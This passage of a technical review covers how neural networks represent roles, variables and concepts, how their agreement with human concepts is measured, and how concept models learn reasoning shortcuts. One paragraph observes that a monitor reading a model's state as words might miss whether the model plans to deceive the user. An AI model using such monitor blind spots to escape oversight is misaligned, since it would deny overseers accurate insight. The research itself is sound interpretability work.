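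Other edits changed a filler. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the model's internal representation of 3 with that of 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. When the researchers edited only the vectors at the word being changed, changes to fillers still worked almost as well, but changes to roles worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to represent a word's identity mainly in the vectors at that word, while its representation of the word's place in the structure is spread across many words.

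They also checked whether the pairs were really made of two parts. They trained the formula without certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject, and then tested it on them. If the network stored each combination as a separate unit, the formula could not work out the missing ones. For almost every network, the formula did better on the missing combinations than separate storage would allow. One exception was GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

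*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) supports the same idea with OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could recover the board position by treating the squares as roles and the colours of the pieces as fillers.

### What the edits leave open

Researchers have to guess the roles before running DISCOVER, so it can confirm a structure but not find one. It also can't show that the network uses exactly the roles they chose. If a network counted letters only from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would still imitate it perfectly. Several other schemes for combining fillers and roles are special cases of the same formula, so a success doesn't identify which one the network uses. The method also describes the finished vectors without explaining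 how the network produces them.

A short symbolic program could do all the tasks perfectly. Much of ordinary language isn't like that, and McCoy and colleagues leave it for future work.

They also discuss why, in earlier experiments, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This is puzzling because networks that build sentences from fillers and roles should easily handle a familiar word in a new role. The researchers suggest that training may create this structure only for combinations the network has encountered. Their own test with "scientist" doesn't settle this, because they withheld combinations from the formula but not from the network.

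Someone who reads a model's internal state as words may also miss the structure. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a method that translates a small part of that state into vocabulary words. They used sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. In three language models, a simple classifier given the full internal vector at the end of the sentence identified who did what about 98% of the time. Given only the part readable as words, it was right 57–59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

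Someone monitoring a model this way might therefore be unable to tell "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". But the readable part sometimes mattered for roles. When the researchers removed its most active components at the noun, one of the three models became much worse at saying who did what.

At the end of the sentence, a classifier trained on some pairs of nouns also failed on a new pair, even with the full vector. Such a classifier would have trouble generalizing to new nouns even if the network represented general roles with tensor products, because the vectors for the two versions of a sentence would differ by (f₁ − f₂) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂), which depends on the nouns as well as the roles.

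### When networks form variables

Logic and algebra also need variables, symbols that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Llama 3 70B. They gave it sequences of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA, such as "lamp river lamp", or ABB, such as "lamp river river". After two complete examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Associations between particular words couldn't have helped, because the tokens were arbitrary.

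The researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, components that move information between token positions. Heads in the early layers mark each token as A or B according to which other token it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in the late layers look up the token that A or B currently stands for. When the researchers copied the internal marks from an ABA problem into an ABB problem, the model's answers shifted as they would if the heads work this way.

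Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when such variables form. They swapped the internal mark for A with the one for B and measured how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule required, which they call the flip rate. The table shows this rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

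| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |

When the data had little variety, the networks found a statistical shortcut that worked, but they formed variables when it had more. Even with 50 or 100 tokens, they eventually formed variables if training continued long after they had learned to give the right answers. The same network can therefore start with statistical patterns and end with something like symbols, and this change can't be detected from its accuracy alone.

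The transformer design did not matter much. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task. How it does the task is unknown. Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama, and they applied the rule differently.

Large models don't form every abstract concept that people might expect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for representations in Llama 3.1 that stay the same when the format of a problem changes. They found such representations for "antonym" across English, French and multiple-choice problems, but not for "previous" and "next". The model represented the step from Tuesday to Monday differently from the task of finding the letter before a star in a row of symbols. It also sometimes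 represented the right concept internally but still gave the wrong answer.

### Learning new meanings while reasoning

The networks described so far formed their concepts during training. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also develop concepts while it works on a problem. They studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought.

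The problems came from Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A disguised version replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "on top of" might become "craves". The rules stay the same, but the solver can no longer rely on what the words normally mean. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the first set of new names. Qwen2.5-32B, its base model without reasoning training, solved 21% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

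The researchers made 15 sets of names for the same actions and recorded the model's vector for each action as it reasoned. In one set, "attack" meant "pick up". Early on, its vector had little in common with the vectors for the words that meant "pick up" in other sets. Their similarity increased as the model reasoned and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. By then, vectors for the same action were similar whatever its name, and vectors for different actions had become less similar.

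To test whether this helped, the team averaged the late vectors for each action across the sets of names and added them at an early stage of new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets, though the average gain was smaller. The averaged vectors helped more than vectors from the same set of names, which suggests that the gain came from the action's function and not some trace of the word. In the early layers, even adding random numbers improved accuracy, perhaps because it disrupted the words' misleading everyday meanings.

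In another test, the researchers replaced the model's own vectors with the averaged ones. The model solved more puzzles when each action got the right averaged vector than when the researchers shuffled the averaged vectors.

The words' original meanings still interfered with the model's performance. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the new names, and was lowest when the names formed a sensible story of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest". A system that used pure symbols would do equally well whatever the names were.

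The base model adapted its vectors in nearly the same way when given QwQ's reasoning to read. The ability therefore seems to come from ordinary language-model training, while reasoning training gets the model to write enough text to use it. This result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, and Kharlapenko and colleagues expect similar results mainly in other planning problems with a fixed set of actions.

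### Unnecessary symbols or reinvented ones

People draw opposite lessons from such experiments. Some think symbols are unnecessary, since nobody built a subject role into GPT-OSS or variables into Li and Webb's networks. Others think the symbolic tradition was right about what thinking requires, because symbols are so useful that networks develop them without being designed to.

For the tasks in these experiments, the first conclusion has good support as a claim about design. But the experiment with the polite tourists makes it harder to defend the stronger view, held by some cognitive scientists, that theories of thinking should not include symbols at all. Researchers treated "adjective for the subject" as something real inside the model and used it to predict what the model would write. Their predictions were usually right, and a theory without roles would have to explain that some other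 way.

But the networks don't contain exact symbols either. A symbolic program would be seriously faulty if an edit to it worked only 90% of the time. The full-stop experiment is more direct evidence. For complicated sentences, the network that reconstructed the text from GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's imitations. McCoy and colleagues think the imitations worked better because they were cleaner versions of a structure that the model implements only roughly. They favour Smolensky's 1988 view that networks only approximate symbol systems. The roughness may be useful, since ordinary language mixes firm rules with exceptions and matters of degree.

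The networks may also not have reinvented symbolic structure by themselves. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks' training data usually come from symbolic systems, such as grammars, mathematics and computer code, so the structure may already have been in the data, as with Lake and Baroni's network. They suggest that symbols describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while neural networks explain how both solve them. McCoy, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues now argue that symbols also describe part of what happens inside the network. A network that developed roles and variables from raw video alone would be better evidence that symbols are useful for more than learning from people.

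None of this shows that networks acquire their concepts as people do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person learns a language from 10 million to 100 million words, and report that language models trained on that much text are considerably less capable. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the higher estimate. Anyone who wants a machine to learn from as little data as a child does may still have reason to build in some of the structure.

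## How agreement between human and machine concepts is measured

Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.776 between Llama 3 70B's vectors and people's similarity ratings. Another team compared the same model with people in a different way and found correlations no higher than 0.16. Both results can be correct because the two methods measure different things.

Researchers compare human and machine concepts by their relations, such as whether two things that people consider similar also have embeddings that are close together. They can't compare the concepts number by number, because nothing in a person's mind corresponds to the fourth number in an embedding. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

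### Correlating two tables of distances

In representational similarity analysis, researchers make two tables for a set of items, one with people's judgements of how different each pair is and one with the model's distance for each pair. The score is the correlation between the two tables, calculated from only one half of each because a full table lists every pair twice.

In this invented example, people rate differences from 0 to 10, and the model's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of its embeddings.

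| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | 1 | 0.4 |
| Robin and penguin | 4 | 0.4 |
| Sparrow and penguin | 4 | 0.1 |
| Robin and hammer | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sparrow and hammer | 9 | 0.9 |
| Penguin and hammer | 9 | 0.9 |

If a and b are the two columns and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

The averages are 6 and 0.6. The numerator is 5.1 and the denominator is √(60 × 0.6) = 6, so r is 0.85. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of distances rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 would mean they have no linear relation.

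The model gets the birds wrong despite a correlation of 0.85 with human judgments. People think the penguin is the unusual one, while the model treats the penguin and the sparrow as nearly identical and sets the robin apart. The correlation is still high because half of the pairs include the hammer, which both people and the model rate as very different from the birds. Without the hammer, the correlation is −0.5. A high score on a mixture of animals, tools and food may therefore show only that a model separates the broad groups.

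The score also needs an upper limit for comparison, because people disagree with one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to set this limit, which is to split the participants randomly into two groups and correlate the groups' tables. A model score of 0.6 is good if the two groups correlate at 0.65, but poor if they correlate at 0.95.

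An older objection is that similarity may not behave like distance. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that people's judgements depend on context and on the order of comparison. Someone might say that a penguin is quite like a robin but hesitate to say that a robin is like a penguin, whereas the distance between them is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still match human judgements well if the weights of the dimensions change with context. For example, size might matter more when someone is choosing a pet, and diet more when stocking a zoo.

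Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the vision models in one study agreed poorly with people, but that applying a linear transformation learned from human judgements greatly reduced the gap. A low score can therefore mean that a model has the relevant information but weights it differently from people.

### Asking for the odd one out

People find it easier to pick the odd one out of three things than to rate a difference from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues took such choices from a collection of more than 4.5 million judgements about pictures of objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes how to get a comparable choice from a model by calculating the cosine similarity of each pair in the triplet and treating the item outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. The score is the share of trials on which the model and the person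 pick the same item.

The four items above form four triplets. In the three that contain the hammer, people and the model both pick it as the odd one out. In the fourth, people pick the penguin and the model picks the robin, so the model agrees with people on 75% of the triplets.

The noise ceiling is the best possible accuracy on each triplet, averaged over all triplets. It is lower when people disagree more. If 60% of people reject the penguin and 40% the robin, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time.

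Random triplets have the same weakness as the hammer example, because they rarely test distinctions within a category. If the objects fell into 20 equal categories, only about one random triplet in 400 would come entirely from a single category, so the score would measure little of how a model relates one bird to another.

Researchers can also ask language models directly to judge similarity. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two items was more similar to a third. They preferred this to reading internal vectors because nobody knows which part of each network to compare, and because it gives people and models much the same test.

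They used 128 objects, which form 341,376 possible triplets, and collected 35,000 answers from each model. From these they built a map of 30 dimensions in which items that the model judged similar lie close together. They then rotated, resized and shifted this map to fit a map based on people's choices, a method called Procrustes analysis. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error that remains) / (squared variation in the human map)

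In this study, scores from representational similarity analysis correlated highly with R², so the choice of formula may matter less than the choice of items and questions.

Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, agreed with people significantly better than models without it. The number of parameters had little influence. Part of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from handling the question better rather than from having more human-like concepts, since a model that misunderstands the question produces a poor map however well it knows the concepts.

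### Comparing groups and good examples

Researchers can also cluster a model's embeddings and check whether the clusters match human categories. The usual algorithm, k-means, searches for a given number of clusters whose members lie close to their cluster's average, without using the human categories.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category:

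AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

MI is the information the two groupings share, E is the amount they would share by chance, and H is their average entropy, which in the example below is the most they could share. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

An AMI of 0.55 does not mean that a model sorted 55% of the items correctly. Suppose a model sorts four birds and four tools into two clusters of four but swaps one bird with one tool. Six of the eight items are in the right cluster, but MI is only 0.189 bits out of a possible 1, and random clusters of the same sizes would average 0.115. The AMI is therefore (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or about 0.08.

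AMI also doesn't measure differences between items in the same cluster. A robin and a penguin both count as birds, but people consider the robin a much better example. To test whether a model captures such differences, researchers can calculate the similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlate these similarities with people's typicality ratings, usually by rank. A rank correlation of 1 means that the model and people put the items in the same order.

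This test assumes that the similarity between an animal's name and the word "bird" reflects how good an example of a bird the animal is. It might also reflect how often people use the two words together. Writers may have more reason to mention that an ostrich is a bird than that a robin is, because readers already know what a robin is.

### Good categories, poor typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to more than 40 language models. The human data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and came from three classic psychology studies published between 1973 and 1978. Two of the studies were by Eleanor Rosch, whose work established that categories have better and worse examples.

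The models included decoders such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which predict the next token, and encoders such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The researchers also tested Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods similar to FastText.

They took two kinds of embedding from each language model. The static embedding is the vector that enters the network before any processing. To get the contextual embeddings, they gave the model a sentence such as "This is a robin." and recorded the vectors for the item at every later layer.

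At each model's best layer, the AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as modern models.

The models therefore learned something like human categories without labels, but the level of agreement is less certain. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates every model's score. Shani and colleagues also report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but their results for individual models include no static value above 0.29, and Llama 3.1 70B is below 0.04 on all three datasets. Those results omit Word2Vec and GloVe, but two older methods could hardly raise the average of more than 40 models that far.

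The typicality correlations were much weaker. The table shows results for the largest of the three data sets, with 552 items.

| Model | Static embedding | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most decoders scored below 0.2 on all three data sets. The small encoders did better with static embeddings, but much of their advantage disappeared at the layers that produced the best clusters. A layer that groups all the birds together may lose some of what distinguishes a robin from a penguin.

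Shani and colleagues describe their typicality measure in two ways. In the main text, they compare each item with its category name, but the captions to the detailed results refer to the centre of a cluster. The captions also state that higher human scores mean less typical items, so agreement should produce negative correlations. Most of the reported correlations are positive, and the main text treats positive values as agreement, so the researchers may have reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. Until someone clarifies this, the finding that the correlations are weak is safer than any conclusion from their exact values.

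They suggest that understanding and generating language may require different designs. In a smaller comparison of models with matched training data, encoders again did better, so differences in data probably don't explain the whole gap. But the tests may also favour encoders. When a decoder reads "This is a robin.", its vector for "robin" mainly has to help predict what follows, which is a full stop here and would also be one if the word were "penguin".

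A test of the decoder OLMo-7B at 57 points in its training showed that most of the agreement on categories appeared early. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved slowly afterwards.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, which is that language models compress information aggressively while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more meaning. They base this on a score that adds a cost for detail to a cost for lumping different things together:

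L = complexity + β · distortion

A lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

Identifying one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. If the items are in two groups of four, someone who knows the group still needs two questions, so the complexity is 3 − (1/8)(4 × 2 + 4 × 2) = 1 bit. With four groups of two, only one question remains, so the complexity is 3 − (1/8)(4 × 2 × 1) = 2 bits. A single group of eight has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight separate items have a complexity of 3 bits.

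Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Large, varied groups have low complexity but high distortion, so the best grouping balances the two. Shani and colleagues set β to 1, which is somewhat arbitrary because β determines how many bits a given squared distance counts as.

The clusters from the models' embeddings had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. This may be due more to the measure than to anything about people. K-means looks for the groups with the smallest squared distances to their centres, which is what distortion measures. Human categories have no embeddings of their own, so their distortion has to be calculated from a model's embeddings.

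Suppose a model's embedding of each animal is a single number: robin 0, sparrow 1, bat 2, penguin 8, cow 9 and horse 10. People divide these animals into birds and mammals. The best two clusters of the embeddings put robin, sparrow and bat in one group and penguin, cow and horse in the other.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and mammals | 1 | 12.67 | 13.67 |
| Best clusters | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

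The human categories score far worse, but only because the model puts the bat near the robin and the penguin near the cow. Scoring both groupings with distances based on people's knowledge of anatomy could reverse the result.

Complexity can also put the human categories at a disadvantage. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are all the same size. Eight items have a complexity of 1 bit when split into two groups of four, but only 0.54 bits when split into groups of seven and one. If a psychologist chooses a similar number of examples for each category, the design of the experiment gives the categories a high complexity.

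A fairer test would use people's own sense of similarity, as researchers have done when studying the words people use. Their method is the information bottleneck, which Shani and colleagues adapted for their score. It weighs a vocabulary's complexity against how accurately a listener can work out what the speaker has in mind. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues found in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) that colour names across languages come close to the best possible balance.

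Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, extended the test to 192 pictures of household containers. They measured similarity by how often 65 Dutch speakers sorted two containers into the same pile. They then measured how far Dutch and French names fell short of the best possible balance, where 0 would be perfect. Among monolingual speakers, Dutch scored 0.16 and French 0.18. When the researchers randomly reassigned the names 10,000 times, the averages were 0.29 and 0.31, and no random version did better than the real one.

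These studies cover vocabularies for colours and containers, so they don't prove that categories such as furniture or fruit are efficient. But they are evidence against treating inefficiency as a general feature of human concepts. Shani and colleagues had no outside measure of meaning, so they used distances between embeddings instead of the listener's accuracy, which may explain much of the difference in results.

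They also found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, across 13 models (correlation −0.20). They take this as a sign that people sacrifice compression for flexibility. The result could equally mean that L doesn't measure anything important for using concepts.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that some models use simpler categories than people do. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name 330 colours. Many used a less complex colour-naming system than English speakers, though some of the larger instruction-tuned models came close to English.

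To see whether the models were only copying English, the researchers invented new names, gave a model some labelled examples and asked it to name every colour. They then repeated the process, each time using a sample of the model's previous answers as the examples. The prompts gave the colours as numbers, without saying what the numbers described. All four large models in this experiment turned random naming systems into efficient ones. Gemini 2.0 produced systems as varied in complexity as those in human languages, while the other three produced simpler ones. A simpler system isn't necessarily more efficient, and the human systems are efficient too, so the difference is in how much detail the systems keep.

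### Why one model can get high and low scores

Shani and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, which was also the main model in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, by Xu and colleagues. The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two studies got different results, but almost everything else about their tests differs.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shani and colleagues |
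|---|---|---|
| Input | Description of an object, after examples of descriptions and their words | The word alone or in "This is a robin." |
| Vector | Just before the model names the object | The word's own vector |
| Human judgement | How similar two things are | How good an example of its category something is |
| Method for categories | Comparison with prototypes of human categories | Clusters found without human labels |
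| Main correlation for Llama 3 70B | 0.776 | 0.15 to 0.16 (static) |

The input may explain part of the difference. The word "orange" has a single static embedding for both the fruit and the colour, but most of Shani and colleagues' items have only one or two meanings. Llama also splits each item into 2.19 tokens on average, and the vectors for pieces of a word may contain little information about the whole word's meaning. Shani and colleagues report that differences in token counts don't explain their results, but splitting words could still lower the scores of all the models that do it.

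Putting each word in a short sentence doesn't solve the problem. At the layer with the best clusters, Llama 3 70B's typicality correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.05. But a sentence like "This is a penguin." adds almost nothing about penguins, whereas a description would list some of their features.

The human judgements could matter just as much. As the hammer example showed, a model can match people's overall similarity judgements and still be wrong about which birds are typical. A typicality test on vectors from Xu and colleagues' method would help separate the explanations. High correlations would mean that the model has the typicality information and that static embeddings are a poor place to look for it. Low correlations would mean that the model matches people's judgements of similarity but not of typicality.

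### Comparing a model's mistakes with a human hierarchy

Another approach doesn't require choosing a layer, because it uses only the probabilities a model gives to its answers. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) assume that a model treats two things as similar if it often confuses them. Mistaking a truck for a bus is more human-like than mistaking it for the sky, because trucks and buses are both vehicles.

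The method starts with a hierarchy that people have written down, such as one that places oak, maple and pine under "tree". The probability of each group is the sum of the probabilities of its members. The researchers then measure how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up:

abstraction match = H(specific answers) − H(groups)

H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. The full measure averages the difference over many inputs.

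Boggust and colleagues illustrate this with three images for which a classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20. The table shows simplified versions of these cases, with entropy in bits.

| Answers at 60%, 20% and 20% | Groups one level up | Entropy before | Entropy after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, pine | Trees 100% | 1.37 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 | 29% |
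| Elephant, mushroom, bus | Three different groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0% |

An ordinary accuracy test would score the three cases the same. This measure shows that in the first case the model identifies a tree with high confidence and is uncertain only about the species.

The classifier sorted small photographs into 100 classes, which belong to 20 groups, and was right 67.7% of the time. Combining babies, boys, girls, men and women into the group "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty about those images. But most of its errors were more serious than confusing related classes, and in about half of them it had spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

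The measure can mislead because it compares a model with a particular written hierarchy, which may differ from the concepts people use when they look at a picture. In the shark case, the hierarchy follows biology and puts sharks with fish, but a person looking at a blurry grey shape in the sea might also hesitate between a shark and a dolphin. The data set also has exactly five classes in each group, so it splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. A model gets a lower score for ignoring that split, although few people would recognize it either.

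This can also reveal faults in the hierarchy or the data. When medical coding experts used the method to examine hospital records, they found that the records did not always classify diseases according to the World Health Organization's standards. They also found known problems in the official disease hierarchy, some of which the organization has since corrected.

With language models, the method can give partial credit for a wrong answer. When asked for the profession of a composer called Push Button, a model favoured "photographer" but assigned nearly all its probability to kinds of artist, so it had the right general category despite getting the occupation wrong. In other cases, models confused occupations with little in common, such as lawyer and painter. Experts who examined the results suspected that these errors came from patterns in the training text.

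### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a concept-based model with an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data. They show how far various networks agree with people, but not whether a concept bottleneck, a logic program or sentence-level prediction would increase the agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues list concept-based models among the methods that aim, at least implicitly, for representational alignment, but this isn't evidence that the models achieve it.

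A model's accuracy doesn't show how closely its concepts match people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that better object recognition models often agree less with human judgements. They also cite a study in which models with either very high or very low agreement with people learned new tasks from few examples better than those in between. A concept bottleneck that loses two points of accuracy could therefore be more or less human-like than the network it replaces.

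Researchers could use the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues to test directly whether a bottleneck makes a network agree more with people. They could train a bottleneck network and an ordinary network on the same images, ask people which of three birds is the odd one out, and compare both networks with the answers. Because all the items would be birds, easy distinctions between unlike objects, such as a bird and a hammer, could not inflate the scores. The researchers would need to compare the layers before the bottleneck as well as the bottleneck itself, because the bottleneck is trained on attributes that people have labelled. If only the bottleneck matched people better, the improvement might reflect those labels and not a change in how the rest of the network represents birds.

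## Whether a named concept in a model means what people mean by it

People interpret a concept bottleneck or neuro-symbolic model by the names of its concepts. If a concept named "red light" is active, they assume the model has detected a red light. But designers choose the names, while training determines what each concept responds to, and training often rewards only correct final answers. The possible mismatch between a concept and its name is the main technical objection to the claim that named concepts bring a machine closer to human understanding. If the objection holds, the model's concepts may not match human ones at all, and their familiar names will mislead the people who rely on the model.

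### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with the driving task mentioned earlier, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The training data give the correct action for each image but do not label the pedestrians or lights that the network has to detect.

Suppose the network activates "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never activates "pedestrian". The rule stops the car for either concept, so the car still stops every time it should. The mistake causes no wrong answers, so training does not correct it. More images would not help, even if they covered every combination of pedestrians and lights.

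The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with a different rule, such as one that allows an ambulance in an emergency to ignore red lights but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

| Actual scene | Detected concepts | Action under the ordinary rule | Action under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
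| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

The emergency rule is sensible and the ambulance follows it exactly, yet it drives at every pedestrian.

Formal safety checks can fail for the same reason. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is active. The proof would be valid but would not make anyone safer, because "pedestrian" is never active when someone is on the road.

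Marconato and colleagues point out that such a reasoning shortcut is harmless if people only need correct actions under the original rule. Shortcuts have appeared in many experiments with standard training methods, but it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications.

### Counting the possible misreadings

The driving task has two concepts, so there are only four possible scenes. That is few enough to count every way the network could misread a scene and still choose the right action.

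| Actual scene | Readings that give the right action | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |

A mapping assigns one reading to each scene, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always give the right action. One is the intended mapping and the other 26 are shortcuts.

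In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, the network can map them onto one another in Mᴹ ways. Suppose the designers add a "green light" concept and let the car go only when there is a green light and no red light or pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give the right actions.

These counts assume that the network can use the whole image to predict each concept. Suppose instead that it predicts "pedestrian" only from the part showing the road and "red light" only from the part showing the traffic light. When there is no pedestrian and no red light, both concepts must be inactive, or the car would stop for no reason. If a pedestrian then appears, the part showing the traffic light doesn't change, so "red light" stays inactive and "pedestrian" must become active for the car to stop. The same argument applies to a red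 light without a pedestrian, so only the intended mapping is possible.

Separate parts do not guarantee the intended concepts under every rule. Under an "exclusive or" rule, the car would stop if there were a pedestrian or a red light, but not both. A network that reversed both concepts would label "pedestrian only" as "red light only" and "neither" as "both", and vice versa. Every action would still be correct, because the car stops in both of the first two cases and in neither of the last two. This leaves two possible mappings, the intended one and the one that reverses both concepts.

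Separating the parts is easy when two digits stand side by side, but in a street scene people have to draw boxes around the objects or use a detector that makes its own mistakes. A detector that can already pick out traffic lights also provides much of the concept's grounding.

### What makes a shortcut possible

The rule determines which concepts the network can swap. If the rule mapped the two driving concepts to a different answer for each of the four scenes, no shortcut would be possible.

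The training data matter too. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and get both sums right. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the data. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one. The sum of two 5s fixes the 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

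This helps explain why the digit-addition systems described earlier could learn the right digits from sums alone. Each pair of identical digits has a different sum. If the network reads the digits separately and the data include all these pairs, no wrong assignment can get every sum right.

The other two causes are the training objective and the network's flexibility. An objective that rewards only correct answers gives the same score to every mapping that produces them, and a flexible enough network can learn any of those mappings.

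Researchers call the concepts identifiable if a model can fit the answers perfectly only by learning the intended concepts. This holds when no shortcut, meaning a set of unintended concepts, fits both the rule and the data. The concepts are not identifiable, even with unlimited data, when several combinations of them lead to the same answer and the network can learn any mapping.

This guarantee also covers models that spread their probability over several readings, as long as mixing readings that give different answers can't make the model more certain of an answer. Common probabilistic systems meet this condition. The proof also assumes that each image determines which concepts are present and that those concepts determine the answer. Real street scenes may violate this assumption, for example when a bus hides part of a pedestrian.

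### Finding a shortcut

Researchers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. The tool countrss estimates how many mappings fit a task, because listing them all soon becomes impractical. It assumes that the network processes each object separately. Another procedure checks, without counting the alternatives, whether the constraints allow only the intended mapping.

After training, the best check is to compare the model's concepts with labels from people. One measure, concept collapse, is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of distinct concept combinations in the data and p is the number the model ever predicts. The model that labels every pedestrian as a red light predicts only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model that swaps pedestrians and red lights predicts all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect model, so collapse has to be used alongside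 concept accuracy.

Without concept labels, researchers can train several models and compare them. If the models give the right answers but disagree about which concepts are present, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that none has, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and penalize the model for getting them wrong. Labelling takes a lot of work, and a flexible network could still be right on every labelled combination of concepts and wrong on the others. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, could supply the labels with less work, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that such models can misidentify even basic concepts.

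Training on several tasks can also remove shortcuts. If the car had to learn the ordinary and emergency rules together, only 4 of the 27 mappings would remain. The model would always detect pedestrians correctly, but it might still be wrong about the light when a pedestrian was present.

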